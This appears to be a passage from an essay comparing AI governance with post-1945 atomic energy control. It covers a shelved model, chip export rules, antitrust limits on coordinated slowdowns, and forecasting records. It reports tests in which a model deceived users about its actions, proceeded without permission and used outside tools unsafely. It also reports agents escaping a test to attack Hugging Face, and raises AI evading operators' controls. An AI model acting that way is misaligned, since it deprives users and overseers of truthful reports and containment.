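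AI leaders usually decide for themselves whether to release a system. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was dropping GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) calls this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without human help, but in tests it was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always truthfully report its actions to users. It also continued without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, Milwaukee Sun).

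The public can therefore check whether AI leaders act on their warnings, which it could never do with Szilard. If Altman calls powerful models dangerous, people can watch what he does when one fails his own company's tests. In this case OpenAI held the model back and presumably lost some sales.

However, cancelling a release does not stop development. OpenAI said it would focus on making later models safer, and it expected them to be even more capable. A model can also do harm before anyone decides whether to sell it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, therefore covers containment during research and monitoring inside the company as well as protections for customers.

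A company that stops alone may fall behind. In July 2026 senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". If the companies slow down together, they may break the law. On 18 September, six days after Amodei proposed a slowdown and the heads of rival companies agreed in public, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company. They accept that any company may slow its own work for safety, but argue that an agreement among rivals to progress more slowly than competition would require is illegal and makes their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their lead lawyer also warns that AI will quickly escape human control, and "could kill us all", if the companies can control safety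 through private deals.

Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver that would cover some conversations about safety. Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley said at a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. AI leaders therefore have more power to stop than the atomic scientists had after 1945, but each leader's power is mostly limited to one company, so they need governments to slow the whole field, as Szilard did.

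### Uranium, models and chips

Lilienthal's board thought it could control atomic energy partly because every chain reaction needed uranium, which had little other commercial use and which inspectors could weigh. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* admitted that protection would be vastly more difficult if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron. Inspectors could also tell some uses apart, since the tracers used in hospitals can't be used in a bomb.

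Nobody can sort the contents of an AI model in this way. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its general-purpose model Astra was its first to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. An attacker needs both abilities, but a software company repairing its products also needs to find flaws, and may need to exploit them to prove they are serious. OpenAI cannot sell defenders a version without the dangerous ability, so it puts safeguards around a single model to block and monitor misuse.

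Such safeguards are rather like denaturing, since the dangerous ability remains but is harder to use. People who have their own copy of a model can often remove its built-in refusals with a little more training. Copying makes the problem worse, because everyone who downloads a leaked model has it and the company still does too, whereas a government that gives away a kilogram of plutonium has a kilogram less.

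Critics of the analogy rely heavily on this difference. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* contrasts nuclear weapons, which are a narrow class of military technology, with AI, which has uses throughout the economy. The article in the *Bulletin* adds that tens of companies and countries are developing AI, which makes its spread much harder to limit. The critics are right about weapons, but the contrast is weaker for atomic energy as a whole. In 1946 Oppenheimer also faced a technology whose peaceful and military uses depended on the same plants and skills. He proposed controlling a material that both uses needed.

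The closest thing to such a material in AI is the advanced chip. Only a few companies can make the best chips, and developers need very large numbers of them, in buildings that use enormous amounts of electricity. The United States already restricts access to these chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Chinese developers had been using such centres outside China to work with Nvidia's chips without importing any.

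The need for that rule points to one way in which chips differ from uranium. A country cannot make a bomb with plutonium that stays abroad, but its programmers can train a model on a computer in another continent. Chips also lack anything like a critical mass. Physics sets the amount of plutonium that a given bomb design requires, whereas better methods keep reducing the computing that a given level of AI requires. Suppose the requirement halves every year:

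chips needed now: 3,200,000

chips needed after five years: 3,200,000 ÷ 2⁵ = 100,000

To keep the same ability out of reach, a government would have to tighten its limit every year and eventually count the chips in ordinary businesses.

Supporters of chip controls can answer with the board's own standard. The consultants thought a scheme could succeed only if it looked no more than a decade or two ahead and could adapt as conditions changed. Chip controls might meet that standard for the most powerful systems, even if they failed for everything else. Some of AI's benefits are also easier to separate from its dangers than the example of Astra suggests. The Swedish radiologists used a specialised program that reads mammograms and could not attack a computer network. Hospitals can have that benefit without general-purpose models, much as hospitals in the 1940s could have had isotopes from a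 modest reactor without the plutonium works at Hanford.

### Harm that nobody decides to cause

A nuclear bomb falls on a city because a government has decided to drop it. Planning to control atomic weapons therefore meant planning to influence governments, either by making cheating visible or by making an attack suicidal. Oppenheimer compared the United States and the Soviet Union to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. Fear of dying might keep both from attacking.

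AI leaders also fear that a system might do serious damage its makers never wanted. Axios reports that Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's board, expects people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if they build it without better alignment, and that he said most people could then die.

If he is right, the peace Franck's committee asked for would not be enough to make AI's benefits safe. A company with good intentions and no rivals could still lose control of its AI, and the threat of retaliation would not correct an engineering mistake. A monopoly would help only if its owner used the extra time to work out how to make AI safe.

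AI would also be harder to inspect. Lilienthal's board worried about officials who would deceive or bribe an inspector, but never about the uranium itself, which weighs the same whether or not anyone is inspecting it. GPT-6.1 Astra gave users false accounts of its own work, and a more capable system with the same fault might mislead the people who test it.

This difference is easy to exaggerate, because several of the dangers on Amodei's list come from human decisions, such as a terrorist using AI to design a virus or a government using it to seize power. Older remedies such as treaties, intelligence and deterrence still have some use in these cases.

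Atomic energy could also cause harm that nobody intended. Tangermann, in *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*, reports that the heads of AI companies fear a conspicuous disaster that would turn the public against their technology, as the 1986 Chernobyl accident turned it against nuclear power. Weinberg's Faustian bargain, which demanded permanent vigilance, is closer to this worry than anything Szilard said about bombs. Chernobyl's operators misunderstood their failing reactor, but the comparison is limited because an AI system, unlike a reactor, might also look for a way around its operators' controls.

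*Today's AI Threat*, a commentary from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, objects to comparing AI with the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack. It suggests nuclear winter as a better comparison, and warns that uncritically equating the AI and nuclear threats could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the arms race's most dangerous dynamics. This warning about rhetoric is useful, but it does not settle how quickly an AI system might do harm, and the people who fear loss of control disagree about that.

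### Forecasts by the builders

The best-informed atomic advisers expected useful power later than journalists did, and they were mostly right. Applying that lesson to AI, by discounting enthusiasts and trusting cautious experts, would have failed badly in recent years.

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and its risks, compared AI forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. What they said would happen in six months usually took between six and 18.

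| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves an open problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054 (median) | Solved in September 2026 |
| Todd, August 2025 | 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94 per cent by September 2026 |
| Todd, August 2025 | 23 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53 per cent by the end of 2025 |
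| Superforecasters | $90 billion in annual revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Most forecasters, including Todd | No large effects on GDP or employment yet | Correct |

The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar reward. OpenAI solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September, and Alpöge proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. Williams notes that superforecasters had given only a 10 per cent chance that AI would solve any further Millennium problem by the end of the year.

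Even Anthropic did not foresee the second proof. Its *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, published on 10 August 2026, described an unsuccessful attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude had raised the proven minimum share of the zeta function's zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6 per cent to 67.2 per cent. The company did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof. It may have been right, since Alpöge and Claude could have used others, but few readers of the announcement can have expected a proof within four months.

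Reactor fuel accumulates slowly and power stations take years to build, which gave Oppenheimer a reason for caution that AI leaders do not have. A company can run an AI model on thousands of computers the day it is finished, and use it to help write the next one.

Todd's scores give only limited support to the grander promises. He covered only 18 months and, apart from revenue, mostly compared forecasts of what AI could do in tests. The atomic forecasts had mostly gone wrong at a later stage. Engineers in Idaho showed that a reactor could power light bulbs within the time Oppenheimer had allowed, but Strauss was still wrong about the electricity bill. AI's high marks in mathematics are a comparable demonstration. The lack of any large effect on GDP so far is consistent with AI either soon changing the economy or disappointing.

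Nobody knows whether company leaders' slight optimism about the next few months applies to longer periods. If their longer predictions also took one to three times as long as expected, Amodei's five to ten years for curing most mental illness would become five to 30. Much of that time would go to work that AI cannot easily speed up. For example, researchers in the Swedish screening trial began enrolling women in April 2021 and published their full results almost five years later, because they had to wait to see which women developed cancer between screenings.
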